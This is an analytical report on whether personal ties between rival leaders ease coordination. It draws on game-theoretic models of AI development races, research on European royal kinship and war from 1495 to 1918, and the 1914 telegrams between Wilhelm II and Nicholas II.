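# Do Personal Ties Among Rival Leaders Make Coordination on Dangerous Technology Easier?

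## What is a personal tie between rivals, and how could it change what they do?

A personal tie between rivals is a relationship between individuals on opposing sides who are relatives or friends, have worked together, or share a social circle. The rivals may be states, research programmes or companies, and the individuals may be monarchs, presidents, scientists or chief executives. Historians, political scientists and economists have asked whether such ties help rivals to coordinate, meaning that each side restrains itself on the understanding that the others will too. This report focuses on the heads of the frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Several of them have known one another for years, and in September 2026 they spoke in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up (Fudenberg and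 Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

Personal ties differ in how long they last and how much rivals learn about each other through them. Kinship lasts whether or not the relatives like each other, but a leader may know little about how his cousin runs a government. Friendship depends on liking, and either side can end it. People who have worked together have seen each other make decisions and keep or break promises, which gives them evidence that an embassy or a market analyst lacks. Members of a shared circle, such as a profession or a university cohort, may feel no affection for each other, but they have acquaintances in common, and news of bad conduct spreads among them.

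A formal institution, such as a treaty or a regulator, binds offices rather than people, so it outlasts whoever signed or founded it, whereas a personal tie lapses when one of the two people dies, loses office or quarrels with the other. An institution may also provide for verification, which means checking that a party does what it promised without relying on its word. Back channels and Track II dialogue fall between ties and institutions. A back channel is private communication between rivals outside official diplomacy or public negotiation, and it often runs along an existing tie. Track II dialogue is organised talks between rival sides by people who hold no official negotiating role, and it can create ties where there were none. Antitrust law also constrains companies by prohibiting agreements between competitors that restrain competition.

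A tie might help in several ways. Most obviously, it can make information more credible, because a listener who knows the speaker well can judge when she is bluffing, and the speaker risks the relationship if she lies. Bargaining also gets easier, since two acquaintances can float an offer and drop it without publicly backing down. A leader who cares what happens to the other may give up some advantage for that reason alone. Within a shared circle, someone who cheats one member loses standing with the rest, which can restrain even people who dislike each other. In a crisis, when each side has hours to interpret an ambiguous move, it helps if someone on one side can call someone on the other and expect an answer. How much these effects matter depends on why rivals fail to restrain themselves.

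### Why rivals fight or race when both would prefer not to

The standard account is the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting, which means there should be a settlement beforehand that both prefer. Suppose two parties dispute $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and the two sides' losses from fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. An explanation of war between rational parties has to identify what keeps them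 from settling inside that range.

One obstacle is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides in the example feel sure of winning, each will hold out for $80, and no split can satisfy them. Talking may not resolve this, because a weak side gains by bluffing and a strong side may gain by hiding its strength. Fearon shows that an announcement that requires no sacrifice does not change the risk of war, because the listener knows a bluffer would say the same thing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but changed little in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had three days earlier predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." In 1904 Japan had trouble conveying its strength. Its leaders knew that their army was better than the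 Russians thought, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have ruined the plan.

A personal tie can partly overcome this obstacle. Words alone fail to convince because a liar loses nothing by them, but a person who lies to a friend or a respected colleague risks losing that person's trust. Fearon allows that repeated dealings can support a reputation that makes words informative. Still, the potential loss has to be large enough relative to the stakes. A minister who thinks his country's survival is in question will probably deceive an old friend, and no friendship would have induced a Japanese general to hand over the plan of attack. A tie can more plausibly correct an honest mistake about the other side's intentions. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which misperceptions that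 both sides know about eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two in conflict. Two people who speak frankly can make a private misperception known to both sides.

Fearon's other main obstacle is the commitment problem: an agreement fails because each side expects the other to gain by breaking it later. He pictures two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise. Playing the game again and again does not help them either, since the one who keeps faith and loses is dead and cannot retaliate. Between states, the same problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage. With costs of $20 a side in the $100 dispute, no settlement is safe once the attacker's chance of winning rises above 70% and the defender's falls below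 30%. It arises again when one side is growing stronger. The rising power cannot bind itself to modest demands later on, so the declining power may prefer to fight now. (Fearon adds a third possibility, a prize that the parties cannot divide, and thinks it rare.)

In Fearon's commitment problems, each side knows the other's motives perfectly, so a frank conversation between friends would tell neither of them anything new. Easier bargaining does not help either, because the parties can find a deal and still not trust each other to keep it. A personal tie can help only by giving a leader more reason to keep the deal, through concern for the other leader or fear of losing standing. That reason applies to one individual, who may not be in charge when breaking the deal becomes tempting.

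### Two games in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a race to build a dangerous technology, where each side can slow down or press on. The table gives one side's payoff in two games that theorists use to model such races.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| This side races, the rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| This side slows, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

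In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by slowing. Now suppose each side also counts the rival's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*. If the rival slows, slowing is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 4. If the rival races, slowing is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, slowing is better when *w* is above 1/3. That is a high threshold, because it means accepting a loss of one unit to give the rival three, which people do for their children but less often for a former colleague. A leader who cares that much about a rival also has a cabinet or a board, which may give the rival's payoff no weight.

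Repeated dealings can also sustain restraint, even between rivals who feel no affection for each other. Suppose each side values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one (the discount factor, which also accounts for the chance that there will be no next round). Both slow down until one of them races, and after that both race in every round. Continuing to slow down is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing first is worth 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Slowing down is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, that is, when δ is at least 1/3. A tie could help by making rivals expect to go on dealing with each other. But the calculation assumes that the side that kept slowing down survives to retaliate. If racing first wins outright and the winner collects 4 in every round, then racing is better however much the rivals value the future, as it was for the gunslingers.

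Cooperation is easier in the assurance game, where each side does best if both slow and worst if it slows alone. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. Two pairs of choices are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone: both slow, or both race.

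Researchers disagree about which game describes an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a sufficiently dangerous race is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop it, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm outruns a steadily rising safety threshold. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, the model's pacing strategy is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a firm may race even though it would prefer that both slowed. In one example, a leading firm whose rival never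 slows earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it eases off and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

In January 2026, in an exchange quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said publicly that they would favour a slowdown if all their rivals joined it. These statements fit both an assurance problem and a prisoner's dilemma, since people in either prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but those in a prisoner's dilemma would then cheat. Fearon thought that a pure assurance problem between two states "would seem easily resolved by communication". It is harder to resolve with the payoffs in the table, because a side that intends to race still gains from the other's slowing (3 instead of 2) and so has a reason to promise restraint. The promise therefore helps only if the listener believes the speaker. If personal ties help anywhere,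 they should help here, by raising *p* above two thirds.

However, the probability that matters is that the rival company as a whole will slow. Suppose a chief executive is 90% sure that her counterpart at a rival company means what she says, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the counterpart can persuade her board, investors and staff to go along. The chance that the rival company slows is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Slowing is worth 2.52 and racing 2.63, so the tie is not quite enough to make slowing the better choice. Perfect trust would raise the chance only to 70%, just above the threshold. Past a certain point, strengthening the counterpart's control over her company helps more than deepening the friendship.

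### How a tie can do harm

A leader may trust a rival too much, and a rival who is also a friend is well positioned to exploit that trust. If she believes her rival will slow with probability 90% but the true probability is 50%, she slows and her expected payoff is 2, whereas racing would have given her 2.5. A tie that makes her more confident but no better informed can therefore leave her worse off than if she didn't know her rival and assumed nothing about him.

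Old colleagues may also hate each other. Suppose that each side in the assurance game again weighs the other's payoff by *w*. A side will then slow only if it puts the chance of the other's restraint at (2 − *w*)/(3 + 3*w*) or higher. Goodwill of *w* = 0.2 lowers this threshold from 67% to 50%, which would have been enough for the chief executive above to slow, provided that her company shared her goodwill. A grudge of the same size, *w* = −0.2, raises it to 92%. Because a grudge raises the threshold by more than equal goodwill lowers it, a circle of old colleagues with one bitter feud may find it harder to coordinate than a group of strangers.

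The effect of personal ties also depends on rivals outside the group. In the September model of Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, so two friends who slow down while a third party overtakes them lose their lead and gain little safety. Even without a hostile outsider, coordination is harder when more rivals must take part. If a company needs four rivals to slow down, and each will do so independently with probability 90%, the chance that all four do is 66%, just under the two-thirds threshold. Ties within a small group don't improve relations with outsiders, and may worsen them if outsiders see an understanding among friends as a plan to shut them out. Antitrust authorities may see an understanding between companies the same way.

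Finally, a personal tie passes information between rivals, which can speed up a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made this point for AI with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

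Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest in every case when no team knows where it stands, because each then has less reason to take risks. When teams know only their own strength, the danger comes from weak teams that take risks to compensate. When they also know each other's strength, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader drops precautions to stay ahead of the runner-up. The last row shows that openness can still be safer than secrecy when enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot.

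A friendship between rival leaders would probably both reveal their capabilities to each other and lower enmity. In the first row of this table, revealing capabilities alone raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If the friendship also halves enmity, the risk falls to 23%. The two effects cancel when enmity falls from 1 to about 0.76, so the risk rises if rivals are cordial enough to talk freely about their progress but remain just as keen to win.

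The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assumed that a lead in performance improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves those odds only slightly, and a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind can be more cautious. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous only in highly decisive races, where the parameter is above about 6 in the paper's main illustration.

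Emery-Xu and his co-authors offer the Cold War as an example of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. American planners believed they were far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Credible news of the true Soviet total might have calmed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the Americans launched their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu's team chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

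Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of 338 people's decisions. The preregistered effects of risk level and personal taste for risk did not appear. The experiment also did not vary how well the players knew each other, so it does not show whether friends would react less sharply.

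Both formal models also leave out agreements, because each side sets its safety level once and cannot respond to a breach. Armstrong and his co-authors concede in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build. When rivals can watch and respond, information about each other's conduct matters as well as information about capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a firm whose progress stays hidden for a time can speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms keep holding back only if that delay is short enough. A personal tie might shorten the delay, though the remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest is an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

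Even news about a rival's conduct can backfire. In their July model, stopping is irreversible, and trust is a firm's belief that its rival is not the type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with high trust, two rational firms hardly ever race forever. At levels in between, the firms could stop at once or race to disaster. Faster news of a rival's stop can at first eliminate the outcome where they stop at once, because each firm prefers to wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when news travels faster still.

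### Telling the effect of a tie from its causes

In theory, then, a tie could help, harm or do nothing, so evidence is needed to tell which. Comparing rivals who have ties with rivals who do not misstates the effect of a tie, because people often form ties when they do because conflict is likely. This is the selection problem. Royal marriages are the classic example, since courts often arranged them to seal a truce with a dangerous neighbour.

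Comparing rivals who have personal ties with rivals who don't can be badly misleading. Suppose that a marriage between two courts halves their risk of war, but courts arrange marriages only when that risk is 40%, and not when it is 10%. The married pairs then fight 20% of the time and the others 10%, so a historian who compares them concludes that marriage doubles the risk of war. The comparison can also make ties look more helpful than they are. Leaders of friendly countries meet more often and like each other better, so a historian may credit their friendship for a peace that would have held anyway. Scientists who belong to one circle may agree about a danger because they read the same papers, rather than because they socialize. And successful back channels are better documented than failed ones, because the people who ran them write memoirs.

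Better evidence comes from ties that begin or end for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A death in the family, an illness or an unexpected election result can remove one of the two leaders while the dispute stays the same. Comparing how the two sides behave before and after such a change is more informative than comparing different pairs of leaders. However, these cases are rare, and other things change in the same years. Experiments can assign acquaintance at random, but their stakes are far lower than those of a war or a technology race.

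Where neither is available, researchers have to rely on records of single cases, which need to be detailed enough to answer fairly exact questions. What did the leader believe before and after the friend's message arrived? Did an order change, and had anyone already proposed that change for other reasons? Could the same message from a stranger or an ambassador have had the same effect? Researchers should also count the cases where close friends or relatives fought anyway, since a collection of averted disasters cannot show how often ties fail.

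## Did kinship between Europe's rulers prevent wars?

From the end of the Middle Ages to the First World War, most European states had a monarch, and many monarchs married their children into other ruling families. Courts treated these marriages as foreign policy. They bargained at length over dowries, inheritance rights and political obligations, and often intended the marriage to end or prevent a war. The Dutch scholar Desiderius Erasmus thought the practice was a mistake. In *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516), he granted that a marriage might bring peace, but not a lasting one, because "as soon as one of the pair dies, the bond of accord is broken".

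A remark by Erasmus gave the economists Benzell and Cooke the idea for how to measure the effect of kinship between rulers (American Economic Association, *Family ties*, 2021). In *A Network of Thrones* (2018), they compared how often pairs of monarchies fought before and after the death of a relative who had connected their rulers. The main estimates in their revised version, published in 2021, differ only slightly from those in the 2018 draft.

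### Rulers, relatives and wars from 1495 to 1918

Benzell and Cooke listed the sovereign Christian monarchies of Europe, matched each ruler to a genealogy of the royal houses, and recorded which countries were at war with each other in each year. They started with the list of wars in Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942), made corrections, and added dates for countries that left a war early. The data cover 865 pairs of countries and contain 88,434 observations, each of one pair in one year. On average, a pair was at war in 4.0% of years. Pairs at peace went to war the next year 0.9% of the time, and pairs at war were still fighting a year later 81.4% of the time. France and Spain fought in 29% of their years together, compared with 1.5% for Sweden and England.

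A living tie between two rulers is a chain of living people in which each person is the parent, child, sibling or spouse of the next. Benzell and Cooke count the links in the shortest chain and measure closeness as 1 divided by that number. If one king's daughter has married another king's son, the chain runs from the first king to his daughter, to her husband, to the second king. It has three links, so the kings' closeness is 1/3. Rulers with no chain between them have a closeness of zero. A second measure also counts longer chains, by analogy with electric current, which flows more easily when it has several routes. Under this measure, two rulers with separate chains of two and five links are 1/(1/2 + 1/5), or about 1.4, links apart. Both measures lead to similar results.

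The share of ruler pairs with a living tie rose from 11% in the 1580s, when the Reformation was dividing Europe's courts, to more than 95% in the 1910s.

The study measures common ancestry separately from living ties, by counting generations back to the nearest shared ancestor. Two brothers have a distance of 1 and first cousins a distance of 2. This number never changes for a given pair of rulers, whereas a living tie can end when a relative who links them dies. France and Spain both had kings from the Bourbon family after Louis XIV of France put his grandson on the Spanish throne as Philip V in 1700. But Philip's father died in 1711, and by 1715 no chain of living relatives joined the two thrones.

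### What a simple comparison finds

The obvious test is whether two countries fought less when their rulers had closer family ties, allowing for how often that pair usually fought and how common war was in Europe that year. Benzell and Cooke find no consistent effect. In the published version, the annual chance of war is about 0.9 percentage points lower when rulers are linked through married children, but the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

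The selection problem is a likely reason, since courts arranged marriages with the neighbours they feared. France and Spain were among the closest of the major pairs over the whole period, with an average closeness of 0.18, and they fought more than any other pair in that group. France and Russia, with an average closeness of 0.013, fought in 8% of years.

### How deaths reveal the effect of a tie

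Suppose King B is married to King A's sister, so two links connect the kings. She dies in childbirth, and the next shortest chain, through a niece and a grandson, has five links. Closeness falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Neither court chose when she died, and a coming quarrel between the kings did not make her death more likely. If wars between such pairs become more frequent after deaths like hers, the courts' choice of marriage partners cannot explain the increase.

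Economists call an event of this kind an instrumental variable. It comes from outside, changes the suspected cause (closeness), and affects the outcome (war) only through that change. To find the effect of closeness itself, researchers divide the rise in the frequency of war after such a death by the fall in closeness.

Benzell and Cooke found 274 people who died while they were on the shortest chain of family ties between two rulers. Each stood between 16 pairs of rulers on average, because a princess's marriage could link her father and brothers to many other courts. Most of the known causes of death were peaceful, with old age, illness and childbirth the most common. The study excludes twelve deaths that might have been related to politics between states. Seven were assassinations, four were executions, and one was that of the Duke of Holstein-Gottorp, who was killed by a cannonball.

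In the five years after one of the remaining deaths, closeness was 0.06 lower, roughly the difference between four links and five. The annual chance of war was 1.65 percentage points higher (95% margin: plus or minus 0.8), an increase of about two fifths over the average of 4.0%. Dividing 1.65 by 0.06 gives 27.5 points per unit of closeness. A tie through married children counts as a third of a unit, so by the draft's estimates, losing it with no other chain to replace it raises the chance of war by 9.2 points a year. The published figure is 9.5 points.

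That larger number is less certain than the 1.65 points it is based on, because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in ties. Going from married children to no tie at all is a change more than five times as large as the typical death produced. The method also measures only what happens when rulers lose a tie, so it cannot show that a new marriage between strangers would reduce the danger by the same amount. Benzell and Cooke tried to test this by looking at rulers whose firstborn children were of opposite sexes and so could marry, but there were too few such marriages to give a clear answer.

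War stayed more frequent for about eight years after a death, about as long as the courts took to rebuild most of the lost closeness. A typical death raised the chance that a pair at peace would go to war by 0.29 percentage points, about a third of the usual rate, and the chance that an existing war would continue by 4.1 percentage points.

The 88,434 pair-years contain much less independent evidence than 88,434 separate observations would, because one death or one war could affect many pairs at once. The war years that fell within five years of a linking death trace back to just 66 such deaths. To check whether the result was a fluke, Benzell and Cooke repeated the analysis 10,000 times using randomly generated deaths that also affected many pairs at once. None of these runs produced an effect as large as the real one.

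The study does not show why living relatives kept rulers at peace, because the deaths it examines removed several possible reasons at once. A daughter at a foreign court could pass messages in both directions. She could also spy, as Catherine of Habsburg did in the 16th century when she sent her father regular reports on the dealings between her husband, the king of Poland, and Muscovy. She could be a hostage whom her father didn't want to endanger, and she might have children who stood to inherit on both sides. Some of these possibilities gave rulers information, and others gave them reasons for restraint.

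### Do the deaths matter only because they break ties?

The method fails if a royal death can cause war in some other way. It might leave a throne empty, put an untried heir in command, or enrage a grieving king. As their main check, Benzell and Cooke look at the deaths of rulers' close relatives, whether or not those relatives linked two courts. War did not become more frequent after these deaths, which counts against grief and general disruption as causes. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the relatives who linked two courts may have held more important positions than the others.

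They also repeated the analysis with narrower sets of deaths and for separate periods. The last column converts the draft's estimates into the yearly rise in the chance of war when a tie through married children ends.

| What the analysis includes | Effect of one unit of closeness | Rise in war when the tie ends |
|---|---|---|
| All apolitical deaths | −27.5 points | 9.2 points |
| Only deaths with a known cause | −30.9 points | 10.3 points |
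| No deaths that stress may have hastened | −26.3 points | 8.8 points |
| Only people who belonged to neither court | −45.1 points | 15.0 points |
| No deaths of rulers | −15.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Years before 1800 | −26.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Years after 1800 | −17.3 points | 5.8 points |

The estimate holds up in every row, but leaving out the deaths of rulers cuts it almost in half. That row matters because the study's list of linking deaths includes Charles II of Spain, who died in 1700, and Emperor Charles VI, who died in 1740. Each left a disputed inheritance that led to a large European war. Those wars would have been likely even if neither man had ever carried a message between two courts. The row limited to outsiders, which has the largest effect, does not solve this problem, because England and France could still fight over the Spanish throne even though its king was an outsider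 to both. The margins of error are wide enough that the estimates with and without rulers could be the same, but a figure nearer to 5 points than to 9.5 seems safer for the effect of the tie itself.

War was already somewhat more frequent just before the deaths of relatives who linked rulers. Benzell and Cooke suggest that dying relatives could no longer act as go-betweens, or that historians date wars from early skirmishes that would have come to nothing had the relative lived. Wright dates the War of the Austrian Succession from 1740, for example, but another standard list dates it from 1739. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither directly.

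### Cousins as rival heirs

Erasmus objected to royal marriages more because they gave each family a claim to the other's lands than because they were short-lived. The grandchildren of a couple married to seal a peace could then go to war over an inheritance. He thought this was why the most closely related rulers fought most.

The evidence weakly supports his view. In the 2018 draft, rulers whose nearest common ancestor was a grandparent had an annual chance of war 2.3 percentage points higher than unrelated rulers, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the published version, the estimate fell to 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.9, and Benzell and Cooke now report no clear relationship. The draft's main analysis, which holds living ties constant, gives a stronger result, with the annual chance of war 3.3 points higher for rulers who shared a great-grandparent or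 a closer ancestor. These are correlations, because no sudden event can change a ruler's ancestry, and they may reflect whatever made the families intermarry.

The Spanish succession shows how the two kinds of kinship can work against each other. In 1660 Louis XIV married the Spanish princess Maria Theresa to seal the peace after a long war between France and Spain. Forty years later her half-brother Charles II of Spain died without children, and Louis claimed the throne for her grandson, which made the marriage a pretext for another war.

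Historians who work from letters and treaties also describe mixed effects. Schönpflug, in *Dynastic Networks*, finds that kinship produced both cooperation and repeated wars between relatives with competing claims. Prussia, Britain and the Netherlands signed alliance treaties in 1788. In 1791 a British and a Dutch princess married Prussian princes in Berlin, and these marriages gave the allies more ways to talk and bargain. But a marriage could also be aimed against another country, as when Prussia and Sweden arranged one in 1744 to frustrate English ambitions in northern Europe.

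### When relatives join a war

Benzell and Cooke's estimate concerns wars between connected rulers, but a tie may also pull a ruler into someone else's war. Their account of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) suggests how. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia, who feared for their religious rights, threw the representatives of the Catholic Habsburgs out of a window in Prague. The next year they offered the Bohemian crown to Frederick V, who ruled the Palatinate in western Germany. Frederick's own lands were weak, but he had powerful relatives. King James I of England was his father-in-law, Christian IV of Denmark was an uncle by marriage, and the ruler of Brandenburg was his brother-in-law. His grandfather William of Orange had led the Dutch revolt against Spain. England, Denmark, Brandenburg and the Dutch all eventually entered the war. On the other side, Philip III of Spain reluctantly came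 to the aid of his Habsburg cousins in Austria.

A map of living kinship ties in 1618 resembles a map of the war that followed, with one Protestant cluster, two Catholic ones, and few links between the religions. Benzell and Cooke argue that Frederick's connections turned a local revolt into a continental war, and that the scarcity of marriages across the religious divide left one less way to calm it. But the effect of kinship is hard to separate from that of religion, because Protestant rulers married Protestants and would have had reason to support them anyway. The divide lasted long after the war. Of the 386 marriages Schönpflug counts in the royal lines between 1700 and 1918, about 85% joined families of the same faith.

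Other evidence makes it more credible that kinship pulled rulers into wars. *Kinship and Conflict* compares 145 ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa, some of which oblige people to defend even distant relatives. Groups with that obligation have more conflicts, and their conflicts are larger and last longer. Among European monarchs, Dube and Harish found that queens pursued more aggressive war policies than kings. They think this was partly because marriage helped queens secure allies.

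So kinship could make any two related rulers less likely to fight each other and still lead to larger wars, when one group of relatives fights another. A study of pairs will tend to miss this effect, because it counts a war between a ruler and his cousin's enemy as a war between two unrelated people.

### How much of the nineteenth century's peace was due to kinship?

Europe's monarchies fought each other much less in the century after Napoleon. Benzell and Cooke compare 1495–1600, when 2.99% of pair-years were at war, with 1800–1918, when 1.36% were. Average kinship closeness rose by 0.045 between the two periods, from 0.073 to 0.118. At the estimated post-1800 effect of 17.3 percentage points less war per unit of closeness, that rise would reduce war by 0.78 points, or 48% of the actual decline of 1.63 points. Big Think, which interviewed Benzell, reports that the share is 45% in the final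 version of the paper.

Benzell and Cooke call the draft's calculation a rough approximation, and it probably overstates the effect of kinship. It leaves out the years from 1600 to 1800. War averaged 4.0% of pair-years across the whole sample, so it must have exceeded 5% in those two centuries. Living ties were spreading then, so other causes of war outweighed kinship. The calculation also counts the peace between relatives but not the wars they may have joined to help each other. And it includes the deaths of rulers, which inflates the estimate if those deaths set off wars over succession.

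Other changes in the nineteenth century also favoured peace. Benzell himself lists the great powers' efforts to maintain a balance of power, their common fear of separatists, and the diversion of armies to colonial conquest. Kinship may have helped with some of these. In 1815 the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia founded the Holy Alliance with a treaty in which they called themselves brothers, and they might have found this harder to do as strangers. But their shared fear of revolution gave them a reason to cooperate whether or not they were related.

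### The cousins' telegrams of July 1914

By 1914 the family network was denser than ever. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and King George V of Britain were first cousins, both grandsons of Queen Victoria. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia was a first cousin of George, a more distant cousin of Wilhelm, and the husband of one of Victoria's granddaughters. Wilhelm's brother, Prince Henry, had married the sister of Nicholas's wife, so the shortest chain of living relatives between Wilhelm and Nicholas had four links. The two emperors had known each other for decades and wrote to each other in English, signing themselves Willy and Nicky.

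On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. Early in July Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do about Serbia, and on 23 July Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum. Serbia accepted almost all of it. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) recounts that Wilhelm, back from a cruise, read the reply on the morning of 28 July and concluded that Austria no longer had a reason for war. He proposed that it occupy some territory near Belgrade until Serbia kept its promises. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not pass the full instruction on to Vienna. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day.

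The first two telegrams crossed early on 29 July. At 1 a.m. Nicholas asked Wilhelm "in the name of our old friendship" to restrain Austria, and warned that he would soon have to give in to pressure for extreme measures. At 1:45 a.m. Wilhelm wrote that he was doing his utmost to bring Austria to an understanding with Russia. But Bethmann Hollweg had composed Wilhelm's message to his cousin, and was concerned partly with who would be blamed if war came.

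At 6:30 that evening, Wilhelm suggested that Russia could remain "a spectator" of the war in Serbia, and warned that Russian military measures would endanger his role as mediator. Nicholas replied at 8:20 p.m., asking why a message from the German ambassador was much harsher than Wilhelm's. He also proposed to "give over the Austro-servian problem to the Hague conference", meaning international arbitration. Wilhelm defended the ambassador in his answer but did not address the proposal.

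Meanwhile the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and the generals had persuaded Nicholas to order general mobilisation, which would call up the whole Russian army. According to Lupşor's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Wilhelm's warning reached Nicholas only after he had given the order. Nicholas withdrew the order as a gesture to his cousin and limited the mobilisation to the forces facing Austria-Hungary.

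At 1:20 a.m. on 30 July, Nicholas thanked Wilhelm and explained that the military measures now in force "were decided five days ago" as a defence against Austria. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but Wilhelm, who had thought he was mediating, took it as a confession that Russia had been preparing all along. "The Tsar has simply tricked us," he wrote in the margin, adding that he too would have to mobilise. In his next telegram he told Nicholas that he alone was responsible for the decision between peace and war. During the day Nicholas's advisers changed his mind again, less than a day after his reversal, and the order for general mobilisation went out by telegraph at 6 p.m.

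On **31 July**, two more telegrams crossed. Wilhelm said Russia could still save the peace by halting its preparations. Nicholas said halting them was "technically impossible", but gave his "solemn word" that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued. That night Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising.

On 1 August, Nicholas accepted that Germany might have to mobilise and asked Wilhelm to promise, as he himself had, that mobilisation did not mean war. Wilhelm answered that he couldn't discuss this until Russia replied to Germany's ultimatum. He ordered German mobilisation, and Germany declared war on Russia the same day.

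Nicholas's solemn word failed because of the commitment problem. Germany's war plan called for defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation weakened Germany's position, whatever the tsar intended. His promise also covered only the period of the talks, and nobody could know what he would do, or what his ministers would make him do, once the army was ready on the border. To rely on this promise, Wilhelm would have had to trust Nicholas's whole government and accept a worsening military position while he waited.

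### The word of a king

Another family message from the same week did a different kind of harm by misleading Wilhelm about Britain's intentions. On 26 July Prince Henry visited George V at Buckingham Palace and asked him what Britain would do. Henry reported to Wilhelm that George had said Britain would try to keep out of the war and would remain neutral. According to George's own note, he said he hoped Britain would stay neutral but feared it would be drawn in if Germany went to war with Russia and France. Wilhelm treated Henry's report as a pledge and reportedly told his navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, that he had the word of a king.

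George could not have given such a pledge, since the cabinet decided British policy. The German ambassador in London had correctly been warning Berlin that Britain would probably not stand aside, but Wilhelm gave more weight to a casual remark between cousins, slightly exaggerated in the retelling. The false reassurance lasted only a few days, until the British foreign secretary explicitly warned Germany on 29 July, but those were the days when Germany could most easily have restrained Austria.

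### Did the emperors mean what they wrote?

Žukas traces a century of disagreement about the telegrams. In 1925 the American historian Harry Elmer Barnes, who wanted to show that Germany was not solely to blame for the war, read them as a sincere exchange in which Nicholas admitted he was helpless against his own court and army. Sidney Fay, whose account was more balanced, also thought Nicholas conciliatory but weak, and saw no realistic hope of peace once Russia ordered mobilisation on 30 July. Luigi Albertini, who wrote one of the most detailed studies of the crisis, considered the telegrams part of real decision-making and believed the tsar was looking for a way out of the crisis until its last days.

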